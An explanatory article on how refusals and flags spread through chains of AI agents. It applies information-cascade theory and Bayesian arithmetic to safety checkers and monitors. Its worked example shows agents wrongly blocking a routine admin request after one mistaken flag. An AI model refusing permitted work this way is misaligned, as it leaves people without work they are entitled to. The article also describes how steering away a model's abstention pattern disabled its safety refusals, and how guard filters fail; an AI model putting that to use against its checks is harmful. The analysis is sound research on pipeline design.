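# Refusal and flagging cascades among AI agents that see each other's caution

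## What is a refusal or flagging cascade?

A refusal or flagging cascade is a series of decisions in which AI agents become cautious because other agents were cautious before them. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with some independence, often by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. Developers often link several agents into a chain or a team in which each can see what the others wrote. A cascade is useful when an early agent correctly refuses a harmful request and later agents follow it, but if the early agent was wrong, the cascade blocks safe work at every later step. In the extreme case, called paralysis, the agents refuse most safe work or leave it waiting for a review that cannot keep up. The idea comes from economics, where theorists in the early 1990s began to model how people come to copy the choices they see others make. Few researchers have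 directly measured how refusals spread between AI agents, so much of the evidence concerns related behaviour.

Suppose a company handles staff requests in five stages. An intake agent reads and sorts each request, a planner breaks it into steps, a worker with access to the company's systems carries them out, a safety checker reviews the work before it takes effect, and a human reviewer handles whatever the agents escalate. A system administrator asks the pipeline to kill some orphaned processes on a test server and delete the credentials of three contractors who left in May. The request is routine and safe. Because it contains the words "kill", "delete" and "credentials", the intake agent flags it as possible sabotage and passes it on.

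The planner would have found nothing wrong with the request alone. With the note attached, it writes a plan that leaves out the deletion, which is the main step, and mentions an open security concern. Given this plan, the worker reports that it lacks the authorisation to continue. The safety checker sees a flag, a truncated plan and a stalled worker, and refuses. The human reviewer, who has forty other files waiting, sees cautious entries from four agents and rejects the request too, even though only the agent that wrote the note found anything suspicious in the request itself, and that agent was mistaken.

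*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of how false facts spread through chains of agents, describes a common design in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without a record of where a statement came from or a measure of confidence. The study covers invented claims in financial analysis, not refusals, but a flag passed on as plain text can lose its origin in the same way.

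### Refusals, flags and abstentions

A caution signal is any refusal, flag or abstention that another agent can see. A refusing agent declines a task because it judges the task harmful or forbidden, as the safety checker did. A flagging agent marks an item as suspect and passes it on, as the intake agent did. An abstaining agent declines to answer or act because it lacks knowledge, input or ability, as the worker did.

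Refusals, flags and abstentions differ as evidence. A refusal is evidence that the request is harmful, at least as far as the refusing agent could tell. A flag is evidence of suspicion, which is usually weaker. A later agent can learn something from an abstention about the abstaining agent and its materials, but almost nothing about whether the request is dangerous. A safety checker would therefore be wrong to count the worker's missing authorisation as further evidence of sabotage.

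Published work does not always distinguish between the terms. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, use "refusal" more narrowly, for declining on safety or ethical grounds. Their audit covered both chat models that refuse and a separate OpenAI moderation service that only flags text.

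Abstention and refusal are distinct behaviours in language models, but they are less separate internally than their definitions suggest. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) extracted two patterns of internal activity from each of three open models, one associated with unanswerable questions (abstention) and one with harmful prompts (refusal). They then added each pattern while the models answered an ordinary trivia question about Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With the abstention pattern, the models replied that the question rested on a false premise or that no such person existed. With the refusal pattern, one model replied that it could not provide the information, and another that it was a harmless assistant and could not comply. But subtracting the abstention pattern also disrupted safety refusals, and the models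 then failed to refuse between 72% and 100% of harmful test prompts. An agent's stated reason for declining is useful to the next agent, but it may not accurately describe why the agent declined.

Whether a flag differs from a refusal depends on whether someone reviews it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a rule-based filter and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions. Each could allow an action, warn, block it, or return "review", which hands it to a human. One judge chose review for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. That judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if a human is available to catch those 47, and 9.8% if not. Changing this scoring assumption reversed five of the study's conclusions. A flag on a safe request delays it by a few minutes if a reviewer clears it promptly, but amounts to a refusal if the reviewer never gets to it.

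A false refusal occurs when an agent refuses or blocks something safe. A false alarm occurs when an agent flags something safe, and a miss occurs when an agent lets something harmful through.

### Four ways for caution to pile up

A pipeline that blocks far too much may do so for quite different reasons, which call for different repairs.

The simplest mechanism is a veto rule. Many pipelines let any single agent stop a request, so every added checker adds another chance of stopping it wrongly. This can happen without caution spreading from one agent to another, even if the checkers don't know about each other.

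Even without any contact, agents that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, tend to wrongly refuse or flag the same requests. If the planner and the safety checker run on the intake agent's model, the word "kill" in a harmless request may cause all three to refuse or flag it. Refusals also overlap between different vendors' models. According to *FalseReject* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, though some of these may be prompts that any careful model would decline.

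An agent can infer something from another's verdict only if it sees that verdict. Each agent has a private signal, which is what it learns from examining the case before it considers what others did. If it also sees an earlier refusal, it can reasonably treat that as evidence, since the refusing agent may have noticed something. A cascade starts when the earlier verdicts completely outweigh the private signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which the best choice for an agent, or for several in a row, does not depend on their private information. Such an agent acts the same way whatever its private signal, so its action gives later agents no new information. In the survey's example closest to refusal, patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of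 them in the queue did. The survey also distinguishes a cascade from a herd, in which everyone acts alike from some point on. Ten agents that each examine a request for a bomb recipe and refuse it on its merits form a herd but not a cascade.

Following an earlier caution signal can be the right thing to do. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave search agents questions whose answers they had removed from the index, and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Two Qwen3 models abstained on 97% of these questions when they saw this report, compared with 23% when the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 changed by only about two points, and these models mostly answered from memory. The abstention here spread from a tool to an agent, so the result bears only indirectly on refusals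 between agents. The abstention was correct in this case, but an agent as compliant as the Qwen3 models would also follow a mistaken one, and the user would not get the answer.

Context effects look similar from outside but don't require reasoning about evidence. A language model continues the text in front of it, and a prompt full of refusals can make another refusal more likely, regardless of what those refusals are evidence for. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, filled a model's history with harmful requests and refusals, then gave it ordinary tasks. After twenty such refusals, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 14.8% of the ordinary tasks, up from none, while Qwen3-30B went from none to 0.8%. However, the earlier refusals were correct and appeared as the model's own words, whereas in a cascade one agent may read another's mistaken refusal. The result also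 doesn't rule out inference, because twenty harmful requests in a row might give a reader grounds to distrust the next one. Earlier refusals don't always make later ones more likely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that having just refused a larger request makes some model families more willing to grant a smaller version and others less willing.

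Only inference and context effects are cascades in the strict sense, because only in those cases does one caution signal cause another. Economists would reserve "information cascade" for cases where following is the best choice given the evidence. For AI agents, a wider definition is more useful, covering any run of decisions in which each agent follows earlier ones regardless of its private signal, whether or not it has good reason to. Researchers can test for such a run by giving the same agents the same request without the earlier verdicts. If the later refusals disappear, the earlier ones caused them; otherwise, the agents share an error or the request really is harmful.

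### The arithmetic of a veto

The cost of a veto rule needs no theory of influence. Suppose each checker raises a false alarm on a fraction f of safe requests, independently of the others. One checker lets a safe request through with probability 1 − f. All n checkers let it through with probability (1 − f)^n, so the pipeline blocks it with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If five checkers each wrongly flag 20% of safe requests (f = 20%), the chance that a safe request gets past all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The pipeline therefore blocks 67% of safe requests.

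| False-alarm rate of each checker | 1 checker | 2 checkers | 3 checkers | 5 checkers | 10 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

Measured false-alarm rates range from 0% to 54%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests safety filters on agents that act in physical settings. The filter Llama Guard wrongly flagged 18.39% of safe instructions when it checked the agent's plan, and 2.68% when it checked earlier, at the perception stage. Another filter, EMBGuard, wrongly flagged 26.76% at the planning stage. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) reports that a general language model acting as a judge blocked between 17% and 54% of harmless debates among agents, depending on the subject,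 while the specialised filter Qwen3Guard blocked none. On programming problems, the judge's false alarms lowered the agents' accuracy by 24.4 points.

The false-alarm rate can vary even for the same model. Yang compared two sets of verdicts from the same version of Claude Sonnet, collected in different ways, and found false alarms on 6 of 379 safe actions in one set and on 76, or 20%, in the other. Five independent checkers would block about 8% of safe actions at the lower rate and about 67% at the higher rate.

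The formula assumes that the checkers err independently, and the result depends on that assumption. If five checkers each wrongly flag 20% of safe requests, the pipeline blocks 20% of those requests when the errors overlap completely and all of them when the errors never overlap. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), two monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests, together flagged 1.8%, compared with 1.99% if their errors were independent. Overlapping errors therefore reduce the number of safe requests blocked when any checker can veto. They also make agreement weaker evidence that a request is unsafe, since five flags caused by one shared weakness provide little more evidence than a single flag.

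A veto does reduce the number of harmful requests that get through. If each of five checkers misses 20% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, all five miss the same one about three times in ten thousand. Shared errors also weaken this protection. Two of Yang's judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

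### How much should one flag count?

The examples below show how inference works. They assume that 5% of all requests are harmful and that each checker's private signal, which reads either "harmful" or "safe", is right 80% of the time for both kinds of request. The signal therefore raises a false alarm on 20% of safe requests and misses 20% of harmful ones. These round figures keep the sums easy, but real checkers are rarely so symmetrical, and 20% would be a high false-alarm rate for a good filter. Dai and colleagues, for example, found that the models in their audit refused only 1.2% to 3.9% of encyclopedia passages on social issues.

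Odds make them easier still. The odds of an event are the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't. If 5% of requests are harmful and 95% are safe, the odds that a request is harmful are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b).

The checker flags 80% of harmful requests and 20% of safe ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 4, from 1:19 to 4:19. Out of 1,000 requests, 50 are harmful and 950 are safe. The checker flags 40 of the harmful ones and 190 of the safe ones, so 40 of the 230 flagged requests, or 17%, are harmful. A single flag from a checker that is right four times in five is thus probably a false alarm, because safe requests are so much more common. Whether a 17% chance of harm is enough to stop the request depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to refuse a safe one.

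A "safe" signal multiplies the odds by 1/4, bringing them to 1 to 76, or a 1.3% probability. A "safe" signal and a "harmful" signal cancel out. Two "harmful" signals raise the odds to 16 to 19, or 46%, and three raise them to 64 to 19, or 77%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if each signal comes from a separate look at the request and the signals' errors are independent.

The reviewer in the company pipeline had four cautious entries to weigh. If the reviewer treats them as four independent "harmful" signals, the odds of harm are 256 to 19, a probability of 93%, and rejecting the request looks like the obvious choice. If the planner, the worker and the safety checker only reacted to the intake agent's note, the reviewer has only one signal, and the probability is 17%. If those three had each checked the request themselves, found it safe and recorded that, one "harmful" signal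 and three "safe" ones would have given odds of harm of 1 to 304, or about 0.3%.

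## When is it reasonable to repeat an earlier refusal?

A reviewer who sees four cautious entries has to guess how many of them rest on a separate look at the request. But even if every agent knew the order in which the others acted and how accurate they were, and drew exactly the right conclusion from each verdict, the agents could still refuse a safe request one after another. Each refusal could be reasonable given what that agent knew. Two economics papers showed this in 1992 for people choosing restaurants, investments and medical treatments. The reasoning also applies to any line of decision-makers who have some private evidence and can see earlier verdicts, though neither paper deals with refusals by machines.

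### How one early choice can settle the rest

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private signal favouring A or B, and all the signals are equally reliable. People arrive one at a time and see where the earlier ones went. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A.

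The second person can tell from this that the first had a signal for A. Her own signal favours B, so the two cancel out. That leaves her with the 51%, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone to A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from watching her. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second and makes the same choice, as does everyone after that. All 100 eat at A, although anyone who could see all the signals would be practically certain that B was better.

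If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have known of one signal for A and one for B. The third person's own signal also favored B, so they would have gone to B, and everyone else would have followed. Joining the herd does not hurt the second person, but it deprives everyone behind her of her information. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

The trouble arises because people see choices and not the reasons for them. Banerjee's formal model hides the reasons more thoroughly. People pick from a continuous range of options, only one of which is right. Each person receives a signal with probability α, each signal is right with probability β, and nobody can tell whether an earlier person had a signal or was merely copying. However large the crowd, the chance that nobody ever finds the right option is

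(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β)).

If half the people have signals and half the signals are right, this comes to one third. If the same people chose without seeing each other's choices, about a quarter of a large crowd would choose correctly. An agent that reads "refused" in a log, with no reason attached, is in much the same position as someone who sees only what others chose, because the refusal may have followed a close reading of the request or no reading at all.

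In the second paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) start with an example closer to refusal. A referee learns that another journal has already rejected the paper he is reviewing. He can't judge its quality perfectly, so the news should tilt him towards rejection, and a third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further that way. They explain some kinds of stigma in the same way. For example, an employer may take a gap in a job seeker's CV as a sign that other employers said no.

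In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that costs one half and is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The first person follows his signal. The second follows his own signal if it agrees with the first person's choice and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two have made the same choice, the third copies them even against his own signal, because the first choice certainly reflects a signal and the second probably does too. If they have made different choices, the third person is back where the first one started. In the long run, the probability of a cascade on the wrong choice is

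(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

When signals are right 80% of the time, the chance of a cascade on the wrong choice is one in seven. Cascades also form quickly. However poor the signals are, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

Once a cascade begins, no further choice adds to the public evidence, so the next person has the same reason to ignore his own signal as the person before him. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a cascade is almost certain to start eventually under fairly mild conditions, one of which is that no private signal is conclusive. The theorem doesn't cover a checker that finds working malware in an attachment, since that checker should refuse no matter how many others have approved.

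### What a mistake costs

The leading examples in both papers treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. Under that assumption, every agent in the previous section's example, where 5% of requests are harmful and signals are right 80% of the time, would approve every request. According to *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), an agent whose signal is right with probability q ignores it whenever the shared belief is above q or below 1 − q. Here the shared belief that a request is harmful starts at 5%, which is below 20%. Even after a "harmful" signal, the request would still be 83% likely to be safe.

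Companies pay for safety checks because they think a miss is much worse than a false refusal. An agent that wants to keep the expected cost of its mistakes down should therefore refuse when

odds of harm > cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss.

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, the agent refuses when the odds of harm exceed 1 to 10, a probability of 9.1%. If a miss is 40 times as bad, the cutoff falls to 1 to 40, or 2.4%. The general model of Bikhchandani and colleagues allows for such a cutoff by letting the cost of adopting vary.

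Now suppose the company passes a request along a line of agents. Each agent sees all the earlier verdicts but none of the reasons, knows how the other agents decide, and then approves or refuses. The company acts on the verdict the agents settle on. The table shows the probability of harm each agent would calculate and what the agent should then do.

| Earlier verdicts | Before its own look | If its signal reads "safe" | If its signal reads "harmful" | Miss costs 10 times as much (refuse above 9.1%) | Miss costs 40 times as much (refuse above 2.4%) |
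|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.3% | 17% | follows its signal | follows its signal |
| One refusal | 17% | 5% | 46% | follows its signal | refuses either way |
| Two refusals | 46% | 17% | 77% | refuses either way | cascade already running |
| One approval | 1.3% | 0.3% | 5% | approves either way | follows its signal |
| Two approvals | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% | cascade already running | approves either way |

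When a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the first agent approves a safe request 80% of the time, and every later agent then approves it too. The first agent refuses the other 20% of the time, but a second agent whose signal reads "safe" will still approve. The second agent also refuses in a fifth of these cases, or 4% of the total, and a refusal cascade begins. In the remaining 16%, the refusal and the approval cancel out, and the third agent starts where the first did. Excluding these restarts, 4 of every 84 cases end in a refusal cascade, so 4.8% of safe requests are eventually refused this way.

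The first agent wrongly approves a harmful request 20% of the time, which is enough to start a cascade of approvals. Another 16% of cases return to the start and face the same odds again, so 20 in every 84 harmful requests (23.8%) end in a cascade of approvals. At this cost ratio, a refusal cascade needs two more refusals than approvals, whereas an approval cascade needs only one more approval than refusals.

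When approving a harmful request is treated as 40 times as bad as refusing a safe one, a single refusal is enough to start a refusal cascade, while an approval cascade starts only once approvals outnumber refusals by two. The two error rates swap, so 23.8% of safe requests end in a refusal cascade and 4.8% of harmful ones end in an approval cascade. With either weighting, more than 97% of requests are in a cascade by the time four agents have acted.

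The switch happens when a miss is exactly 19 times as bad as a false refusal. An earlier refusal and a later "safe" signal cancel out, so an agent that has both is back at odds of 1 to 19 that the request is harmful, the same odds it would hold knowing nothing about this particular request. If those odds already justify refusing, the agent refuses despite its "safe" signal, and so does everyone after it. With symmetric signals of equal quality, then, one refusal starts a cascade when an agent with no evidence of its own would already refuse. Prior odds also decide Banerjee's restaurant example, where A had a 51% chance of being the better restaurant before anyone arrived. In a pipeline of agents, an instruction such as "if in doubt, refuse" therefore also affects how far a mistaken refusal spreads, because it lets a single refusal outweigh the next agent's own reading.

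One error can also be so much worse than the other that looking at the request makes no difference. If a miss is more than 76 times as bad as a false refusal, even the first agent should refuse after reading "safe", because a 1.3% risk is already too high. The line then refuses everything, without any agent having influenced another. If a miss is less than 4.75 times as bad, the line approves everything. Better signals would widen the range between these thresholds.

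### What the group loses

Suppose instead that five agents look at the request separately and someone counts their private signals. A majority decision is wrong only if at least three of the five signals are wrong, which happens 5.8% of the time for safe and harmful requests alike. At both cost ratios, majority vote is the best possible way to use five such signals. The next table compares the methods over 1,000 requests, 950 safe and 50 harmful. Total cost is in units of one false refusal and is calculated from unrounded counts.

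| Cost of a miss | Who decides | Safe requests refused | Harmful requests approved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One agent alone | 190 | 10.0 | 290 |
| 10 times | A long line of agents | 45 | 11.9 | 164 |
| 10 times | Five pooled signals | 55 | 2.9 | 84 |
| 40 times | One agent alone | 190 | 10.0 | 590 |
| 40 times | A long line of agents | 226 | 2.4 | 321 |
| 40 times | Five pooled signals | 55 | 2.9 | 171 |

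The line does much better than a single agent, so agents are right to take earlier verdicts into account. But errors by even a line of a hundred agents do nearly twice as much harm as errors from pooling five signals, because most of the hundred add no information. When a miss does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, an average of 1.4 private signals determine the verdict on a safe request and 2.1 determine the verdict on a harmful one, however many agents follow.

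It's hard to point to an agent that made a mistake. Take the second agent in the line when a miss costs 40 times as much. The first agent has refused, its own signal reads "safe", and it puts the chance of harm at 5%. Approving would cost it 2 on average (5% of 40), and refusing would cost 0.95. Refusing is clearly better. But in refusing, it gives the third agent no hint that it looked at the request and found nothing wrong. The fault lies in what the agents can pass on to each other, and more careful reasoning by any one of them wouldn't repair it. (Agents that reason less carefully, and count copied verdicts as separate evidence, have further problems of their own.)

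Bikhchandani and colleagues compare two arrangements. In one, people see only their predecessors' actions, and in the other they also see their predecessors' signals. Behaviour is identical in both until a cascade begins. In the first arrangement, the cascade then continues unless something from outside disturbs it, though a small amount of new public evidence may be enough. In the second, later people still see each new signal, even if the person who received it followed the crowd, so a long enough run of contrary signals reverses the cascade.

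The loss is worse when agents can only approve or refuse, because such a verdict reveals far less about what an agent found than a finer-grained answer would. Banerjee describes a variant in which people estimate a number and can choose any value. Each estimate then reveals exactly what that person knew, so later people can build on it, and the estimates converge on the truth.

Banerjee also shows that a large enough group can do better if the first several people choose without seeing each other's choices. They lose whatever they could have learned from each other, but everyone who chooses later can see several independent opinions. Similarly, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient seeking a second opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

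### When the earlier agent knows more

So far we have assumed that every agent is equally good at spotting harm. Often an earlier agent will be better placed to judge the request. It may run on a stronger model, or it may have seen an attachment or account history that the pipeline didn't pass on. If a later agent never saw the incriminating evidence, its "safe" reading is weak evidence that the request is harmless.

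Suppose the earlier agent is right 95% of the time. Its refusal multiplies the odds of harm by 19, from 1:19 to 1:1. If a later agent's own signal is 80% accurate and indicates "safe", the odds fall by a factor of 4, which leaves a 20% chance of harm. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, the cutoff for refusing is a 9.1% chance of harm, so the later agent should refuse even though it considers the request 80% likely to be safe. With these numbers, a single earlier refusal should override the later agent's "safe" signal whenever the earlier agent is right more than about 88% of the time.

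Following a better-informed agent can leave the group worse off, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider what happens when the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, with both outcomes equally likely and both errors equally bad. Everyone else defers to the first person, so the whole group's decision depends on one signal. If the first person's signal is slightly less accurate than the others', the second person relies on his own, and everyone from the third person on is better off. Someone who decides late and has an unusually accurate signal can also break a mistaken cascade. They conclude that it may be best for the least accurate people to decide first, but doubt that this order would arise by itself. A pipeline designer can choose the order, which is a reason to put the most capable checker near the end instead of at the intake.

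Another good reason to let agents see earlier refusals is that a user whose request is refused can keep asking other agents until one agrees. If the agents can't see earlier refusals and their errors are independent, a harmful request that gets five tries will succeed 67% of the time. If they can see them, and accepting a harmful request is 10 times as bad as refusing a safe one, they should refuse any request that has already been refused twice. A harmful request then succeeds 36% of the time, however many agents the user tries. However, 4% of safe requests are mistakenly refused twice and never get through, compared with about 0.03% that fail after five tries when agents can't see earlier refusals. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many users with harmful requests would keep trying.

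### From people to language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, apply this theory to sequences of language-model agents. In each agent, a language model reads a text and answers a few fixed questions about it, such as whether a comment is insulting or promotes violence. A separate program, which they call a Bayesian engine, combines these answers with earlier agents' verdicts, using data on how often each answer occurs for hateful and non-hateful users. It then picks the verdict with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the verdict, but not the text or the answers. Jain and Krishnamurthy argue that this restriction is realistic because it protects users' privacy and because long inputs cost more and may not fit into a model's context.

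They prove that such a sequence reaches an information cascade after a finite number of agents with probability 1. The proof tracks the public belief, the probability that someone who had seen only the verdicts would assign to each possible state of the world. On average, the next verdict doesn't change this belief, because the belief already accounts for any predictable change. This makes it a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. But as long as verdicts depend on what the agents privately read, each new verdict shifts the odds by at least some fixed proportion. The belief can't converge while it keeps shifting by that much, so the verdicts must eventually stop depending on what the agents read.

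The result still holds if each agent shares its observations with a fixed number of later agents, provided those agents use the observations in place of the corresponding verdicts. Sharing with the next few agents can therefore delay a cascade but doesn't rule one out. Jain and Krishnamurthy also design a controller that keeps agents sharing until the public belief is strong enough, then lets them herd.

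The paper's numerical examples concern labelling, which is closer to flagging than to refusing. In one, agents running on Mixtral-8x7B read a user's posts to decide whether the user spreads hate speech. The model's readings were right 80% of the time for both kinds of user, the same accuracy as in the worked example above. Two runs with different starting beliefs both ended in a cascade, one of them wrong. In a larger set of runs, agents placed users on a six-step scale from not hateful to extremely hateful. When the agents started out at least 41% confident that the user was not hateful, they settled on that verdict after a few observations, whether or not it was true. These were cascades of approvals, so when the user was hateful, one agent after another failed to flag them. The theory predicts herding, but whether agents herd towards caution depends on their starting belief and the costs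 they assign.

Jain and Krishnamurthy also argue that a more accurate language model delays herding, because it takes a stronger public belief to outweigh a more reliable signal. This argument seems incomplete, because a more reliable signal also moves the public belief further each time. In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, the second effect is larger, so more reliable signals make cascades start sooner, although more of those cascades are correct.

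Two of the theory's assumptions matter for refusals. The first is that each agent gets a fresh piece of evidence. This is plausible in the hate-speech example, where each agent reads a different comment by the same user. In the company pipeline, all the agents judge the same request, so shared errors make a second refusal weaker evidence than the theory assumes, and an agent that gives it full weight will refuse too readily. The theory fits better when one account sends a series of requests, a different agent handles each, and every agent can see the earlier decisions.

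The second assumption is that agents weigh earlier verdicts by Bayes' rule. Jain and Krishnamurthy's agents do this because their engine is built to. An ordinary language model that finds a refusal in its prompt has no such engine and may give the refusal too much weight or too little. Arghal and colleagues had language models play both the agents in a sequence and a planner that controls how accurate the agents' signals are. The planner's behaviour broadly followed the theory but departed from it in ways that suggested non-Bayesian reasoning.

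## Why do some cascades break easily while others persist?

In the line of agents where a miss is 10 times as bad as a false refusal, an agent refuses once the odds of harm exceed 0.1. Two refusals raise the odds to 16:19, or about 0.84, and start a cascade. Later refusals add no information, so the odds are still about 0.84 after two hundred of them.

Suppose a human colleague looks at the administrator's request, finds it routine and posts a note that every agent can read. If the note is as reliable as one agent's signal, it divides the odds of harm by 4, to about 0.21. An agent whose own signal is "safe" then arrives at odds of 0.05 and approves, while an agent whose signal is "harmful" goes back to 0.84 and refuses. Verdicts depend on private signals again, so later agents can learn from them. From here, a safe request ends in approval 76% of the time. If the note was wrong and the request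 is harmful, the agents still settle on refusal 95% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if one more public signal, no better than a single agent's, could make the next agent use its own signal again. The signal has to be public because agents that get a "safe" reading but refuse anyway don't reveal that reading. One signal can be enough because public evidence stops accumulating once it outweighs one agent's strongest possible signal. According to the survey, the public record never holds much more than two signals' worth of evidence.

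The timing of the note also matters. If the colleague had posted it before any agent acted, the odds would have started at 1 to 76. A "harmful" reading would only have brought them back to 1 to 19, below the cutoff, so every agent would have approved from the start and the note would have begun a cascade of approvals.

All of this assumes that agents follow each other for information. If an operator penalizes an agent for approving what another agent refused, the agent has a reason to refuse even when it has evidence that approving is safe. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that uniform behaviour is much more stable in models where those who deviate are punished.

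### Counting copies as evidence

Fragility also depends on agents knowing that most of the refusals are copies. Under naive inference, an agent treats each earlier decision as separate evidence, even if it was copied, so each refusal multiplies the odds of harm by 4. Ten refusals in a row raise the odds to 4¹⁰/19, or more than 55,000 to 1, when the correct odds are still 0.84 to 1.

In this example, naive and careful agents start refusal cascades equally often, on 4.8% of safe requests, because until a cascade begins there are no copies to miscount. Once one begins, a cascade among naive agents gets harder to break with each refusal. After ten refusals, the eleventh agent would need nine separate notes like the colleague's before its own reading could affect its decision again, and every further refusal adds one to that number. A reviewer can therefore correct the mistake easily on the first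 day, but a week later may find that no ordinary evidence is enough.

*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) models naive people, who understand that others act on private signals but forget that others also learn from those before them. If 100 people walk into restaurant A one after another, a careful observer infers at most about two signals in its favour, while a naive observer infers 100.

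Their main model gives people every advantage. Each person states a probability instead of choosing yes or no, and private signals can be extremely strong, so careful reasoners would eventually find the truth. A naive third person nevertheless counts the first person's signal twice, once from the first statement and once from the second, which already includes it. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. In simulations, about 11% of naive lines ended up fully confident in the wrong answer. By the tenth person, only 0.2% of careful reasoners gave the truth a chance of 5% or less. Replacing verdicts with finer scores would prevent an ordinary cascade, but it doesn't help agents that count the same score many times over. (The proof that naive beliefs always run to certainty had a gap, which Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, closed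 without changing the result.)

A small team that keeps talking can make the same error. Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who take turns indefinitely and get a fresh signal each time. The group may settle on the wrong answer even though any member could learn the truth by ignoring the other two.

The same paper gives a ceiling on how often a correct reasoner can be both confident and wrong. When the truth is "safe", the probability of being at least q sure of "harmful" cannot exceed

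prior odds of harm × (1 − q)/q.

If the prior odds of harm are 1 to 19, a correct reasoner can be 99% sure of harm on at most about one in 1,900 safe requests. If a pipeline's agents are that sure about safe requests much more often, they are misreading their evidence somewhere, but we can't tell from this limit alone whether copied verdicts are the cause.

Naive inference is an extreme case, and Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, studies milder ones. In this model, some people see earlier choices, others decide alone, and nobody can tell which is which. If people estimate the share of copiers roughly right, those who decide alone keep adding new evidence and the copiers end up choosing correctly. If they guess much too low, they can become increasingly sure of the wrong answer. If they guess much too high, they dismiss even a long run of agreement as copying,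 and a few contrary choices are enough to change their minds, again and again. An agent that distrusts every earlier verdict would therefore be hard to trap in a cascade, but it would also never settle on a correct refusal.

### When agents post only their flags

In many logs, an agent that flags a request leaves an entry and an agent that finds nothing leaves none. Suppose ten agents separately review a safe request and each has a 20% chance of flagging it. At least two will flag it 62% of the time. A reader that sees two flags and ignores the silent agents puts the odds of harm at 0.84 to 1 and refuses. If the log also showed the other eight agents' clearances, the odds would be about 1 to 78,000.

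A careful reader would ask how many agents had looked and did not flag anything. Two economic models show what happens when everyone asks this. In both, people can see when others invest but not when they decide against it, so investing corresponds to flagging.

In Herrera and Hörner (2012), *Biased Social Learning*, people arrive at random times and see when earlier investments took place. If the investments are flags, each new flag sharply raises the belief in harm, and each quiet stretch lowers it, because somebody probably looked and found nothing. Agents can make this inference from silence only if they know roughly how often others look. The group is sure to learn the truth when private signals can be arbitrarily strong, and Herrera and Hörner prove that hiding one choice doesn't change this condition. With weaker signals, cascades can settle on either choice.

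Whether hiding clearances produces more flags depends on the signals. Let F₁ and F₀ be the probabilities that a harmful or a safe request gives a signal no more alarming than x, and let f₁ and f₀ be the matching densities. The quantity that matters is the hazard ratio,

[f₁(x)/(1 − F₁(x))] / [f₀(x)/(1 − F₀(x))].

As silence continues, agents need a more alarming signal before they flag. If the hazard ratio rises with x, silence reassures them less and less as that threshold rises, so they stay readier to flag than if they saw each clearance. This makes an eventual flag more likely, whether the request is harmful or safe. In a version of the model that ends with the first investment, the average outcome is also worse. If the hazard ratio falls with x, both results reverse. One-sided logs therefore make careless agents more cautious, but don't always have that effect on careful ones.

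*Aggregate information cascades* (Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, 2011) studies people who know only how many others have chosen the visible option, not their own place in line. Guarino and colleagues prove that a cascade can then form only on the visible option. If agents cleared everything whenever the flag count was zero, no agent would ever flag. A zero count would then carry no information, and each agent would do better to follow its own signal. When flags are visible and clearances are hidden, ideal reasoners can therefore fall into a flagging cascade but never into a clearing one. People in the laboratory often did not behave this way.

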